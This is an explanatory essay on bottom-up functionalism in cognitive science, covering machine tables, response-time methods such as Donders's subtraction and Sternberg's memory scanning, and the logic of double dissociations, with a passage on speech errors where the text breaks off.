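# Inferring How a Mind Is Organised from What It Does: The Bottom-Up Functionalist Method

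## What is functionalism, and what does working from the bottom up mean?

Functionalism is the theory in the philosophy of mind that what makes a mental state a pain, a belief or a desire is its causal role: what causes it, which other mental states it leads to, and what behaviour follows. The material that carries out this role does not matter. Philosophers fully developed the theory only in the last third of the twentieth century, partly under the influence of early computing. It suits psychologists because it lets them describe a mind without first knowing how the brain carries it out. Using the bottom-up method, they can record what people do in a task, including their mistakes and hesitations, and then work back to an inner organisation that would produce that behaviour.

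The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the theory with a deliberately simple account of pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain. Pain tends to make the sufferer anxious, convince him that his body has been harmed, and make him want the pain to stop. It also makes him wince or moan, unless a stronger desire prevents it. In humans, the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres might fill this role. If a silicon state fills the same role in a Martian, the Martian is in pain too.

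### A vending machine with two states

Philosophers often explain functionalism with a vending machine. The one in *Common-Sense Functionalism* sells a Coke for $1, takes $1 and 50-cent coins, and gives change. It needs two internal states: S1, when the customer has paid nothing towards the next drink, and S2, when the customer has paid 50 cents.

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
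| 50 cents | No output; go to S2 | Coke; go to S1 |
| $1 | Coke; stay in S1 | Coke and 50 cents change; go to S1 |

A 50-cent coin has no visible effect in S1 and produces a Coke in S2, so a list that pairs each coin with one response cannot describe this machine. The description has to mention something inside the machine that differs between the two occasions. A description of a mousetrap doesn't need to mention anything inside it. As a handout for MIT's *24.09 Minds and Machines* points out, anything that produces the right output for the right input is a mousetrap, whatever happens in between.

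What is S1, though? The table defines it partly by way of S2, and S2 partly by way of S1, which looks circular. The standard way out comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who built on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. One replaces the names of the states with variables and claims only that states related in this way exist. For the vending machine the definition runs as follows. A machine is in S1 if and only if there are two states x and y such that

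- in x, $1 yields a Coke and leaves the machine in x, while 50 cents yields nothing and moves it to y;
- in y, 50 cents yields a Coke and $1 yields a Coke and 50 cents, and either coin moves the machine to x;
- the machine is now in x.

The names "S1" and "S2" have dropped out of the right-hand side, and only coins, Cokes and relations between states remain. The philosopher Ned Block, in *What Is Functionalism?* (2007), an essay first published in 1980, does the same for a toy theory of pain on which pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow:

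y has pain if and only if ∃x₁∃x₂ (pin pricks cause x₁, and x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises, and x₂ causes brow wrinkling, and y has x₁).

Block calls this theory ridiculously simple. A serious theory would have hundreds of clauses but the same form.

The states in between separate functionalism from behaviourism, the older view that a mental state is only a tendency to behave in certain ways. Behaviourists could not define mental states by behaviour alone. Someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if he believes it is ice cream and does not care more about losing weight, so a definition of the desire has to mention beliefs and other desires. Hilary Putnam added the case of perfect actors, people who are in pain but have exactly the behavioural dispositions of people who are not. On the functionalist view, these people have an inner state that causes things, even though none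 of the usual behaviour appears. This matters for the bottom-up method because it makes behaviour evidence of a mental state rather than the state itself.

The vending machine's table doesn't mention metal or electricity. One builder could store the 50-cent credit with a latch that the first coin pushes down and the second releases. Another could use an electronic circuit with a single bit of memory, and a third could put a clerk behind the panel who keeps the first coin in a saucer. The pushed-down latch, the switched bit and the coin in the saucer are all S2. Block even imagines a machine whose parts are spread around the world and communicate by radio. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for the idea that physically different states can play the same role. Block thinks multiple realisation makes it very unlikely that any single physical state is common to everything in S1 or,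 by the same reasoning, that any single brain state is common to everything in pain.

Block adds that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine desires a dollar; the claim concerns systems with far more complicated tables. The analogy is also limited because a machine table puts the whole system into one state at a time, whereas a person can want coffee, believe that it is raining and have a sore knee at once. That is one reason most functionalists now prefer Ramsey-style definitions, which allow many states together.

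### Where the roles come from

A definition in this style needs a theory to start from, and functionalists disagree about which. Analytic functionalists take the roles from common sense. They collect what nearly everybody knows about pain or belief (injuries hurt, people who want coffee tend to order it when they have no stronger reason to avoid it) and take these platitudes to define the words. Psychofunctionalists take the roles from scientific psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers who developed the view. A psychologist building a theory of memory posits the decay of a "memory trace", which is not a common-sense idea, to explain why people forget. The theory also says that stress affects this decay in particular ways. If the theory succeeds, any process that plays that part in the system is trace decay, regardless of its chemistry.

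Block objects that the platitudes in the common-sense version are so loose that perhaps even the economy of Bolivia could satisfy them. Defenders of this version reply that ordinary people know more about the mind than they can list on demand, and that patient questioning brings out the rest. Psychofunctionalists can draw finer distinctions, such as between depression and mere sadness, and can drop a category such as hysteria if no evidence supports it. But a theory based on laboratory research may differ so much from the ordinary notion of belief that it no longer describes beliefs, and its fine detail may exclude creatures whose psychology only roughly resembles that of humans.

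The bottom-up method belongs with psychofunctionalism, because such a theory would get its roles from careful observation of performance. But a researcher can use the method without accepting the philosophy. Block separates functionalism as a theory of what mental states *are* from functional analysis, a research strategy that explains how a system works by what its parts do and how they fit together. A psychologist could believe that pain is a type of brain state and still use this strategy.

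### Capacities and components

Inferring a mind's inner organisation from its abilities is difficult because each ability need not have its own part. The philosopher Matt McCormick, in *Questions about Functionalism in Kant's Philosophy of Mind*, quotes a warning on this point from Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor distinguishes a list of the mind's capacities from a census of its faculties, which is "a theory of the structure of the causal mechanisms that underlie the mind's capacities". People who agree about the capacities can still disagree about the faculties. For example, two psychologists may both accept that people can name pictures and read words aloud, but one posits a single store of word sounds for both tasks and the other posits two. Adding to the list of things people can do will settle their disagreement only if some item on it would come out differently with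 one store than with two.

The two are easy to confuse because capacities also break down into smaller capacities. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* (Atkinson, 1998) quotes an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins. Someone who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper uses simpler skills, such as multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 and 1. These are still things the *person* does, so they don't show that the brain contains a part for adding 5 and 1. The breakdown describes the method taught at school, and as far as anyone knows, it doesn't constrain the underlying machinery.

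Describing the machinery requires a different sort of claim. Atkinson's example is a well-known model of face recognition that Bruce and Young published in 1986, drawn as boxes joined by arrows. One box analyses expressions, another stores familiar faces, another holds what the viewer knows about particular people, and another produces their names. The arrows show which boxes feed their output to which others. Each box is a component that the theorist posits to explain what people can do with faces, and the diagram doesn't specify which tissue does the job. Such a diagram is a scheme of functional organisation. It can be wrong in ways that the account of long multiplication cannot. For example, it might show two stores where there is only one, or an arrow might point the wrong way.

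### Cummins's three steps, and Ryle's regress

Cummins also gave the best-known account of how such schemes explain anything. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* sets it out in three steps:

1. Specify the function to explain, that is, the regular way in which the system turns inputs into outputs.
2. Break this function down into an organised set of simpler functions, and break those down again where necessary.
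3. Stop when the remaining functions are so simple that a physical mechanism can carry them out, and explain that mechanism by causal laws. Cummins calls this last step subsumption.

The third step responds to an objection that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised in 1949, before cognitive psychology existed. Ryle was attacking the idea that intelligent behaviour comes from inner mental operations. If a psychologist explains remembering by a process that searches a store, the search needs explaining too, because searching itself takes some intelligence. If the explanation is more mental processes, those need explaining in turn, and so on without end, a problem called Ryle's regress. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner made much the same complaint, that someone who attributes behaviour to a mental event still has to explain the mental event.

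Step two is not a defence on its own. In 1960 the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues described sawing a board as a loop: test whether the board is in two pieces, saw if it is not, and test again. They then broke sawing down into two smaller loops, one for pulling the arm back and one for pushing it forward, which could be broken down further. Each round adds detail, but also more boxes that need explaining. For the procedure to work, the new functions must be simpler than the one they replace, and the breakdown must eventually reach parts that work by physics or chemistry alone. The vending machine reaches such parts quickly. "Remember the 50 cents" becomes "keep the latch down", and keeping a latch down involves no remembering.

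Colour vision is a real case in which researchers completed all three steps, though slowly. Isaac Newton split sunlight with a prism and proposed that any colour a person sees is a weighted mixture of seven primaries. Thomas Young suggested three in 1801, Goethe suggested two in 1810, and others later proposed four. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell settled the minimum number in 1856 by showing that three primaries are enough to express any colour that people perceive.

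Colour matching shows how a fact about mixing lights can become a claim about the eye. A person looks at a test light and adjusts the strengths of several other lights until their mixture looks the same. The two patches may look identical even though they differ physically, so the visual system must be discarding most of the information in the light. If the eye has three types of detector, and each type signals only how strongly it responds, then two lights will look alike whenever they produce the same three responses. An experimenter needs three adjustable lights to reproduce three independent numbers, so three types of detector would explain why three lights are enough. They would also explain a common form of colour blindness, in which a person has only two working types and can match colours with two lights.

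The physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz developed this into a biological theory in the 1860s. He proposed three kinds of "nerve fibre", sensitive mainly to red, green and blue respectively. He had their sensitivities overlap to explain why mixtures of the three primaries fail to match some pure spectral colours. Helmholtz admitted that he had no anatomical basis for the theory. Other scientists accepted it anyway, because it predicted the results of colour-mixing experiments and explained colour blindness.

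The anatomical evidence came later, in the twentieth century. In 1983 Dartnall and colleagues reported that the pigments in the eye's cone cells absorb light most strongly at the wavelengths the theory required. Recordings from single cones, which Schnapf and colleagues published in 1990, confirmed that the cones' sensitivities overlap. The last step is chemical. A pigment molecule changes shape when it absorbs light, and this change sets off the cell's response. This step involves no smaller observer inside the cone, so the regress ends there.

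Measurements confirmed Helmholtz's detectors more than a century after he proposed them. He was wrong to think of them as fibres, but this hardly mattered because the theory only required three overlapping detectors of some kind. This is about as good an example of the method working as we could expect, but it was also an easy case to test. The detectors lie at the very edge of the nervous system, where an instrument can reach them one cell at a time, and theories of memory or grammar can't be tested that way.

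### Same answer, different procedure

A scheme that predicts every output correctly may still be wrong about how the system produces those outputs. For example, Anna and Ben each sort the cards 7, 3, 9 and 1 into rising order. Anna looks through all the cards for the lowest, lays it down, and then does the same with the cards that are left. Ben takes the cards as they come and puts each one in its place among those he has already laid out.

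| Cards laid out | Anna's row | Ben's row |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 7 |
| Two | 1, 3 | 3, 7 |
| Three | 1, 3, 7 | 3, 7, 9 |
| Four | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 7, 9 |

Both finish with the same row whatever cards they get, so they are *weakly equivalent*, which means that the same inputs lead to the same outputs. They are not *strongly equivalent*, a term the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn reserved for systems that also follow the same procedure and build it from the same basic operations. Suppose a third person, Carla, follows the same procedure as Ben, but Ben sees at a glance which of two numbers is larger, while Carla has to count up from one to find out. Comparing two numbers is a basic operation for Ben but takes Carla several steps, so these two are not strongly equivalent either.

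Psychologists want strong equivalence. A theory that described how Anna sorts cards would be false of Ben, even if it always predicted his final row correctly. Besides their half-finished rows, the two differ in how many comparisons they make. Anna must compare all the remaining cards each time she looks for the lowest, so sorting *n* cards always takes her *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for a set of twenty. The number Ben needs depends on the order in which the cards arrive. If he checks each new card against his highest card first and works downwards, he needs only 19 comparisons for twenty cards that are already in order, but 190 for twenty in reverse order. An observer could therefore tell Anna and Ben apart by timing them, without questioning either.

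### From performance to scheme

McCormick names the bottom-up method and describes it briefly. He writes that functionalists often examine data on human performances, such as speech acts, the tensing of verbs and the binding of visual data (the joining of features such as colour and shape into one seen object). From these data they produce a scheme of the mind's general functional organisation. If researchers discovered different performances, or if human cognition had been different, functionalists would need a different or amended scheme.

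McCormick's functionalist works from the bottom up by starting with performance, what people say and do, rather than with neurons. Evidence from the brain may help her correct the scheme later.

The vending machine in the MIT handout illustrates both the inference and the revision. An observer who cannot open the machine puts in a quarter, and it lights up "25¢". She puts in another and gets a Coke. After two purchases she has good reason to infer two internal states, one for no quarters received and one for one quarter. Then somebody buys a third Coke and the machine shuts down. Two states explain everything she saw before the shutdown, but not the shutdown itself. The machine's state must also depend on how many drinks are left. The handout's full table has six working states (three, two or one drinks available, each with or without a quarter already in) besides the shutdown.

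McCormick describes the bottom-up method to contrast it with Immanuel Kant's. Several philosophers have read Kant as an early functionalist. McCormick thinks they are wrong, chiefly because Kant works top-down, from the bare fact that a mind makes judgements to what any such mind must contain. The description of the bottom-up method is short, probably because it is there for contrast, and it does not explain how one gets from a record of verb tenses to a box in a diagram.

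He does explain why the method has to rely so heavily on data. A functional account connects to the world only at its inputs and outputs, and functionalism itself has no rule for dividing up the work between them. Kant thought he could settle the division by reasoning alone, but functionalists have to discover it by studying the system. Until they look inside it, most of their evidence is its performance.

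## How does behaviour become evidence about inner organisation?

Final outputs do not reveal the procedure behind them, whether they are Anna's and Ben's identical rows of cards or a program's replies in a conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated the style of a humanistic psychologist by fitting each incoming sentence into a template and building a reply from it. Some people who talked to ELIZA were very hard to convince that it wasn't human, although Weizenbaum had never meant it to model the understanding of language. A few years later psychiatrists could not reliably tell the conversations of another program, PARRY, from those of people with paranoia. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* uses ELIZA as its example of weak equivalence.

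Psychologists therefore look at the by-products of processing. Nobody who sorts cards is trying to make 19 comparisons, or to take a certain number of seconds, but the procedure has these effects anyway. Pylyshyn listed three kinds of evidence of this sort:

- *Relative complexity evidence* concerns which problems are harder than others, usually judged by how long people take. Ben is slower when the cards arrive in reverse order, and Anna is not.
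- *Error evidence* concerns which mistakes people make. If Anna overlooks the 1 on her first look, she lays down the 3 and then the 1, so a low card ends up too late in the row.
- *Intermediate state evidence* concerns what a person has worked out partway through, such as a half-finished row.

Behavioural measures bear on a proposed inner organisation only through a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects the measure to an internal process. For response times, the usual assumption is that more steps take more time. Much of the argument about response times has been over what else one must assume.

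### Donders's subtraction

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used response times in the 1860s to measure how long a mental process lasts. In his simple task, a person felt a mild shock to the foot and pressed a key as soon as possible. In his choice task the shock could come to either foot, and each foot had its own key. Donders reasoned that the choice task contained everything in the simple task plus one extra stage, deciding which foot it was:

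T(simple) = detect + respond

T(choice) = detect + decide + respond

T(choice) − T(simple) = decide

If someone takes 200 milliseconds in the simple task and 270 in the choice task, the decision took 70 milliseconds. These times are invented but realistic. According to slides for a University of Edinburgh course, Donders found a difference of 67 milliseconds for the two feet and 154 milliseconds for telling red from white.

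The subtraction works only if each stage waits for the one before it to finish and if adding a stage leaves the others unchanged. Psychologists call the latter assumption pure insertion. By 1895 critics had questioned both assumptions, and it is easy to see how pure insertion might fail. In the simple task a person knows which key he will press and can hold his finger ready. In the choice task he has to be ready for either key, and so may press more slowly:

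| | Detect | Decide | Respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task | 120 ms | none | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| Choice task | 120 ms | 40 ms | 110 ms | 270 ms |

The subtraction still gives 70 milliseconds, but the decision took only 40. Donders had only the totals, which are the same whether or not pure insertion holds.

### Additive factors

The psychologist Saul Sternberg avoided this difficulty by keeping the same stages in every condition. In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), he proposed varying two aspects of a task, called factors, and testing whether their effects on mean response time add together.

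Suppose people see a digit and press one key if it is odd and another if it is even. The experimenter makes the digit clear or smudged, and the keys light or stiff. Smudging should slow the recognition of the digit, and stiff keys should slow the movement of the finger. In this invented example, smudging costs 60 milliseconds whichever keys people use:

| | Light keys | Stiff keys |
|---|---|---|
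| Clear digit | 400 ms | 430 ms |
| Smudged digit | 460 ms | 490 ms |

Now the experimenter uses light keys throughout and varies the brightness of the screen instead. Smudging costs 60 milliseconds on a bright screen and 120 on a dim one:

| | Bright screen | Dim screen |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 400 ms | 430 ms |
| Smudged digit | 460 ms | 550 ms |

The effects in the upper table are additive, and those in the lower table interact. Suppose the total time is *r* + *m*, where the recognition time *r* depends only on the print and the movement time *m* only on the keys. Subtracting the time for a clear digit from the time for a smudged one then cancels *m*, so smudging must add the same delay for both kinds of key. If both factors affect recognition, this cancellation doesn't occur, and a smudge may well cause a longer delay on a dim screen. Additive effects therefore suggest two separate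 stages, and an interaction suggests a shared one.

Sternberg's method does not need pure insertion, because it does not involve adding or removing stages. It still assumes that stages follow one another and that each factor changes the length of its own stage without affecting the others. Researchers using the method infer separate stages from additive effects, but two factors that act on a single stage could also happen to have additive effects. Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages*, made this kind of objection using the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell the name of a different colour. The intensity of the colour and the match between word and colour have additive effects on response time. Using existing computer models of the task and of decision-making, they argued that this pattern does not require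 discrete stages. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, disputed their argument, which he thought rested on misconceptions about the method. If Stafford and Gurney are right, additive effects are still what one would expect from separate stages, but they do not rule out other explanations.

### Searching a list in memory

Sternberg's best-known experiment applies the same strategy to a single stage by varying how much it has to do. In the main procedure of *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966), a person saw one to six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. A warning signal followed two seconds after the last digit, and then a test digit appeared. The person pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not, then tried to recall the list in order. Eight undergraduates did 144 test trials each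 and pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of them. With so few errors, Sternberg could assume that they nearly always had the right list in memory, so differences in response time reflected how they used it.

Mean response times rose in a straight line as the lists got longer, by about 38 milliseconds per digit:

mean response time ≈ 397 ms + 38 ms × (number of digits in memory)

This gives 435 milliseconds for a list of one and 625 for a list of six. Sternberg took the slope, 38 milliseconds, to be the time it takes to compare the test digit with one remembered digit. The 397 milliseconds cover everything that doesn't depend on the list's length, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand.

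The slope also bears on *how* people search. When the answer is "no", they must check every digit. When it is "yes", they could stop at the match, which on average comes about halfway through. For a list of *s* digits, a search that stops at the match needs (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average, and an exhaustive search, which always runs to the end of the list, needs *s*:

| Digits in memory | "No" | "Yes", stopping at the match | "Yes", exhaustive search |
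|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 |

If people stopped at the match, the line for "yes" answers would rise only half as steeply as the line for "no" answers, a difference of about 19 milliseconds per digit. For lists of two to six digits, Sternberg found that the slopes differed by about 3 milliseconds per digit, well within the margin of error. He concluded that people search the whole list even after they have found the digit.

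Lists of one digit were an exception, with "yes" answers 50 milliseconds faster than "no" answers. This doesn't support a search that stops early, because faster "yes" answers to the shortest lists make the "yes" line steeper, and stopping early should make it shallower. A second experiment, in which six people kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind over many trials, gave almost the same slope, 38.3 milliseconds per digit, and no such exception.

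Sternberg suggested why it might make sense to keep searching after finding the target, though this seems wasteful. Perhaps the comparisons are fast, but checking whether any of them produced a match is slow, and the search has to pause for it. It would then be quicker to go through the whole list and check once at the end.

Nobody could have discovered this by asking the participants. They reported silently rehearsing the digits, but the scan covers 25 to 30 symbols a second, about four times as fast as people can say digits to themselves. Sternberg therefore treated rehearsal as a separate process that keeps the list in memory for the search. Vision researchers have since used slopes similarly to study how people find one object among others.

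Still, the straight line and the equal slopes are averages. Sternberg's own analysis suggested that people differed in how fast they scanned, and they may also differ in how they search. Corbin and Marquer, in *Effect of a simple experimental control* (2008), point out that most later studies dropped his requirement to recall the list after each trial. A follow-up, *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2009), found exhaustive search only when participants had to recall the list, and then only in some of them. The search that describes a group's average may therefore not be the one every member uses. People also may not compare the digits one after another. Sternberg showed that the increase in response time was too large for a parallel search with independent comparison times, but other parallel models can predict the same times as serial ones.

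### Errors and half-finished work

Two schemes that predict the same rate of errors may predict different kinds of error. In 1986 Michael Dawson and Richard Harshman studied which letters people confuse when they rely on iconic memory, the very brief memory of something just seen. The confusions were asymmetric, with people mistaking E for F more often than F for E, and E for L more often than L for E.

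If people identified letters only by judging how alike they are, it would be hard to explain why they mistake E for F more often than F for E, because E is exactly as similar to F as F is to E. Dawson and Harshman proposed that people recognise a letter by accumulating its features, which for E are a vertical line and three horizontal ones. Someone who misses the bottom line is left with the features of F, and someone who misses the upper two is left with those of L. To mistake F for E, a person would have to register a line that isn't there. The asymmetry therefore follows if people miss features more often than they invent them.

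Errors can be evidence that two memory stores are separate. In experiments by Alan Baddeley and others in the 1960s, people who had to hold words in mind for a short time confused words that sounded alike, even when they had read the words rather than heard them. Similarity of meaning caused far less trouble in the short term, but it did produce errors in long-term memory. If short-term and long-term memory used one store with one way of coding words, the same kind of similarity should have caused trouble in both.

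To study intermediate states, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while they solved problems. One was the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. The obvious first step is to add the right-hand column, where two 5s make 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. Newell and Simon split the transcript into short phrases, treated each as a state of knowledge, and drew a graph of the steps from one state to the next, including where the person gave up on an idea and went back. One man's graph had 238 points. Newell and Simon inferred 14 rules from it, each of the form "if this is the situation, do that", and wrote a program that used them. The program accounted for about 80 per cent of his graph.

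This is a close match, and a much stricter comparison than checking that the man and the program both got the sum right. But Newell and Simon had taken the rules from the same man's transcript, so a better test would be using them to predict his steps in a new problem.

### Which operations are basic?

Even a complete record of the steps may not show which of them are basic, as comparing two numbers was for Ben but not for Carla. Psychologists usually look to neuroscience for help, as they did with the cones of the eye. Pylyshyn proposed a test that needs only behavioural evidence. He reasoned that a basic operation is a fixed part of the mind, so learning a new fact should not change how it works. An experimenter measures a process, changes what people believe about the task, and measures the process again. If the process changes in a way that makes sense given the new belief, it is *cognitively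 penetrable* and therefore not basic. If many different relevant beliefs make no difference, it is *cognitively impenetrable*, as every basic operation must be.

The standard example concerns mental images. Stephen Kosslyn had people memorise a map, picture it, and focus on one place. He then named another place, and people took longer to scan to it the further away it was on the map. Kosslyn concluded that images are spatial by nature and that this is a fixed feature of the mind. Liam Bannon got the same result but suspected that the instructions had produced it. People had to press a button when they "arrived" at the second place, which implied that the journey should take time. When he instead asked for the compass bearing of the second place from the first, distance no longer affected the response time.

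Pylyshyn took this to show that the scanning effect depends on what people think they are supposed to do. A defender of images could reply that giving a compass bearing doesn't require scanning, so Bannon changed the task as well as the belief. An experimenter who applies the test has to be sure that people are still using the same process, but that is part of what the experiment was supposed to find out.

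### From brain damage to separate components

Brain damage provides another kind of performance data, since a patient may lose one ability and keep another. One such patient is weak evidence for separate components. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gives the example of someone who can still read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern is little reason to posit a separate component for them. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that researchers need a second patient with the opposite pattern, and he called the pair a *double dissociation*.

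*Double Dissociation* (2010), by the philosopher Martin Davies, discusses two famous memory patients. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could repeat six digits in order, within the normal range. KF had suffered a severe head injury. When he heard two digits he could repeat only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words as well as anyone. KF's case contradicted the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. If that were right, damage to his short-term memory should have ruined both. When Shallice first heard about KF from his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, he told her that such a patient was theoretically impossible.

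The inference from the two patients to separate components needs several premises:

1. HM performs normally on short-term memory tasks and badly on long-term ones, and KF does the reverse.
2. The normal mind consists of components that work somewhat independently, so an injury can damage one and spare another.
3. HM and KF had the same arrangement of components before their brain damage, and healthy people share it. Davies calls this *universality*.
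4. Damage can remove or weaken components and the connections between them, but it cannot add new ones. The undamaged components carry on as before. Psychologists call this *subtractivity*.
5. A difference in difficulty between the tasks does not explain both patients.
6. So the best explanation is that repeating digits depends on at least one component that long-term learning can do without, and the other way round.

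The conclusion allows the two abilities to share other components. It also says nothing about where in the brain any of them are.

Subtractivity matters because the patients are supposed to show how healthy minds work. If KF's brain had grown a new route into long-term memory after his injury, his scores would be evidence only about his own rebuilt mind. Davies points out that a patient may use intact components in a new way to get round his problem without violating the assumption. Universality allows people to differ in how well a component works but not in whether they have it.

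The fifth premise is harder to secure than it looks. Consider two patients with damage to the same single system, and two tasks that both depend on it. Performance on Task I holds up well until the damage is severe and then collapses. Performance on Task II declines steadily. The invented scores might look like this:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 10% | 40% |

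Patient A does better on Task I than on Task II, and patient B does better on Task II than on Task I. Shallice calls this a *resource artefact* because it resembles a double dissociation even though there is only one system. The sign of the artefact is that A does better than B on both tasks. He therefore requires the patients to cross over, as HM and KF do, with each doing better than the other on one of the tasks. If more damage to a system never improves performance, differences in how badly one system is damaged cannot produce this pattern.

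Even then, other explanations remain. Two tasks might use the same two components but rely on them to different degrees, or there may be no distinct components at all. Shallice's example is two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each can see where the other cannot, but nobody would conclude that each patch of the visual field has its own component.

### Plaut's network

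In *Double dissociation without modularity*, the psychologist David Plaut (1995) turned this possibility into a working model. He used a connectionist network, a computer model in which many simple units pass activity to one another and training adjusts the strength of their connections. He and Shallice had developed the network earlier to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". The network reads words by way of their meaning. One set of connections runs forward from the letters and produces a rough version of the meaning. Another set runs in a loop between the meaning and some "clean-up" units, and refines this into the exact meaning.

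Plaut's network uses every connection to read both concrete words, such as "chair", and abstract ones, such as "truth". Concrete words differ only in having more features of meaning. When Plaut removed 20 per cent of the forward connections from the letters, the network read abstract words very badly and concrete words much better. When he removed 70 per cent of the connections to the clean-up units, it read concrete words worse than abstract ones. Both patterns occur in real patients.

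This happens because the extra features of concrete words support one another, so the clean-up loop can recover a concrete word's meaning from a poor first attempt. Abstract words get less help from the loop and depend more on a good first attempt. *Commentary on Thomas* observes that, by standard neuropsychological reasoning, this result would be evidence of separate modules for concrete and abstract words. Plaut built the network, so he knew it had no such division.

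The computer scientist John Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), thinks that Plaut differs from defenders of the inference more in terminology than in substance. In Plaut's network, the forward connections and the clean-up loop are separate parts that do different jobs. A researcher who inferred two separate parts from the double dissociation would have correctly counted the parts but misidentified what they do. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had found that, in simpler networks without separate parts, damage produces dissociations in one direction only, excluding very small networks and other confounding effects.

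Another of Plaut's results is harder to reconcile with this reply. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, note that random damage to *either* pathway in his model could produce *either* deficit, depending on which connections were lost. They then built a simpler network with only two sets of units, one for word sounds and one for word meanings. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from sound to meaning produced double dissociations at every level of severity. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired performance only on concrete words, which they took as a sign that the network had partly divided up the work during training. But the double dissociations came from damage to a single set of connections,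 so a researcher who inferred two parts from them would be mistaken.

### What a double dissociation is worth

Davies accepts all this but denies that it undermines neuropsychology. A double dissociation does not *prove* that there are separate components, but he finds few neuropsychologists who clearly claimed that it did. They were using inference to the best explanation, as other scientists do. When theorists had only box-and-arrow models, separate components were practically the only explanation available. Networks such as Plaut's provide alternatives, so researchers now have to compare the candidates.

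He puts the comparison in terms of probability. Let T₂ be a theory with two routes, T₁ a theory with one, and DD the finding of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem then gives

Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

The last ratio is how probable the two-route theory was, relative to the one-route theory, before the finding. The preceding ratio measures how far the finding shifts that balance. Suppose a psychologist starts out thinking one route is four times as probable as two, and thinks a double dissociation is three times as probable if there are two routes as if there is one. The new ratio is 3 × 1/4, or 3/4. The finding has tripled the odds of two routes, but one route is still slightly more probable.

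Real numbers for this kind of inference are hard to find, but Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow supplied some in 2006. They trained a single-route network to produce plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, removing a random 1 per cent of the connections from each. By their strictest standard, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one did the reverse. From these results Davies estimates the probability of a double dissociation on a single-route theory at about 1.3 in a million, the chance that two copies picked at random would form such a pair.

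This result doesn't yet count decisively against the single route. Davies notes that nobody can judge the shift without a matching figure for a network with two routes, and suggests an experiment that would provide it. Neuropsychologists also look for unusual cases to write about rather than picking patients at random, and the rare pattern will eventually turn up in a large enough collection of damaged networks or people. Plunkett and Patrick Juola had made a related point in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), describing the apparent double dissociations in their network as the two tails of a bell curve.

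How often each deficit occurred may be more useful than the fact that both did. In the single-route network, one deficit was more than a hundred times as common as the other, and Plunkett and Bandelow would expect two routes to produce a more even balance. Researchers could therefore count how often each deficit occurs among patients. The location of the damage can also help. Teuber's original definition required the two patients to have lesions in different places, but cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition. Plunkett and Bandelow accept that the case for separate mechanisms is stronger when the lesions do not overlap, and Davies argues that they are right to do so.

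Some researchers prefer to get this evidence from brain scans of healthy people. They infer that two tasks use different processes if the tasks produce different patterns of brain activity. The neuropsychologist Max Coltheart objects that a theory with two components does not predict where in the brain any activity will occur, so a scan cannot support it. Davies replies that such a theory doesn't predict double dissociations either, because the two components might lie so close together that no injury could damage just one. Both inferences need extra assumptions about how the mind's components relate to the brain. The philosopher Edouard Machery compares them in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* and argues that the inferences from scans are weaker than those from dissociations. That is a reason to keep studying patients, though it doesn't make any particular double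 dissociation good evidence. Chater thinks researchers have to judge each case on its merits, together with any relevant experiments and models.

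## What have speech errors and verb tenses shown about how speech is produced?

Slips of the tongue by healthy people are much easier to find than patients like HM and KF. Garrett (1975), in *The Analysis of Sentence Production*, records a speaker who meant "suicide is a form of murder" but said "murder is a form of suicide". Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, records another who meant "keep a tape" but said "teep a cape". Linguists call both slips exchanges because two elements swap places, whole words in Garrett's example and opening consonants in Fromkin's.

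An exchange shows that the speaker plans ahead. "Murder" was due five words later, so it must already have been available when the speaker opened with it. Garrett's linking hypothesis is that two elements are likely to change places when the speech system is handling them at the same moment and represents them in the same way. On this hypothesis, if nouns nearly always change places with other nouns, the system is representing grammatical class when word exchanges happen. It is not using class when sound exchanges happen if consonants change places regardless of the class of word they belong to.

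### Which elements change places

Garrett and his colleague S. R. Shattuck collected about 3,400 slips, mostly over three and a half years. These are his counts for the exchanges of whole words and for the exchanges of sounds between two different words:

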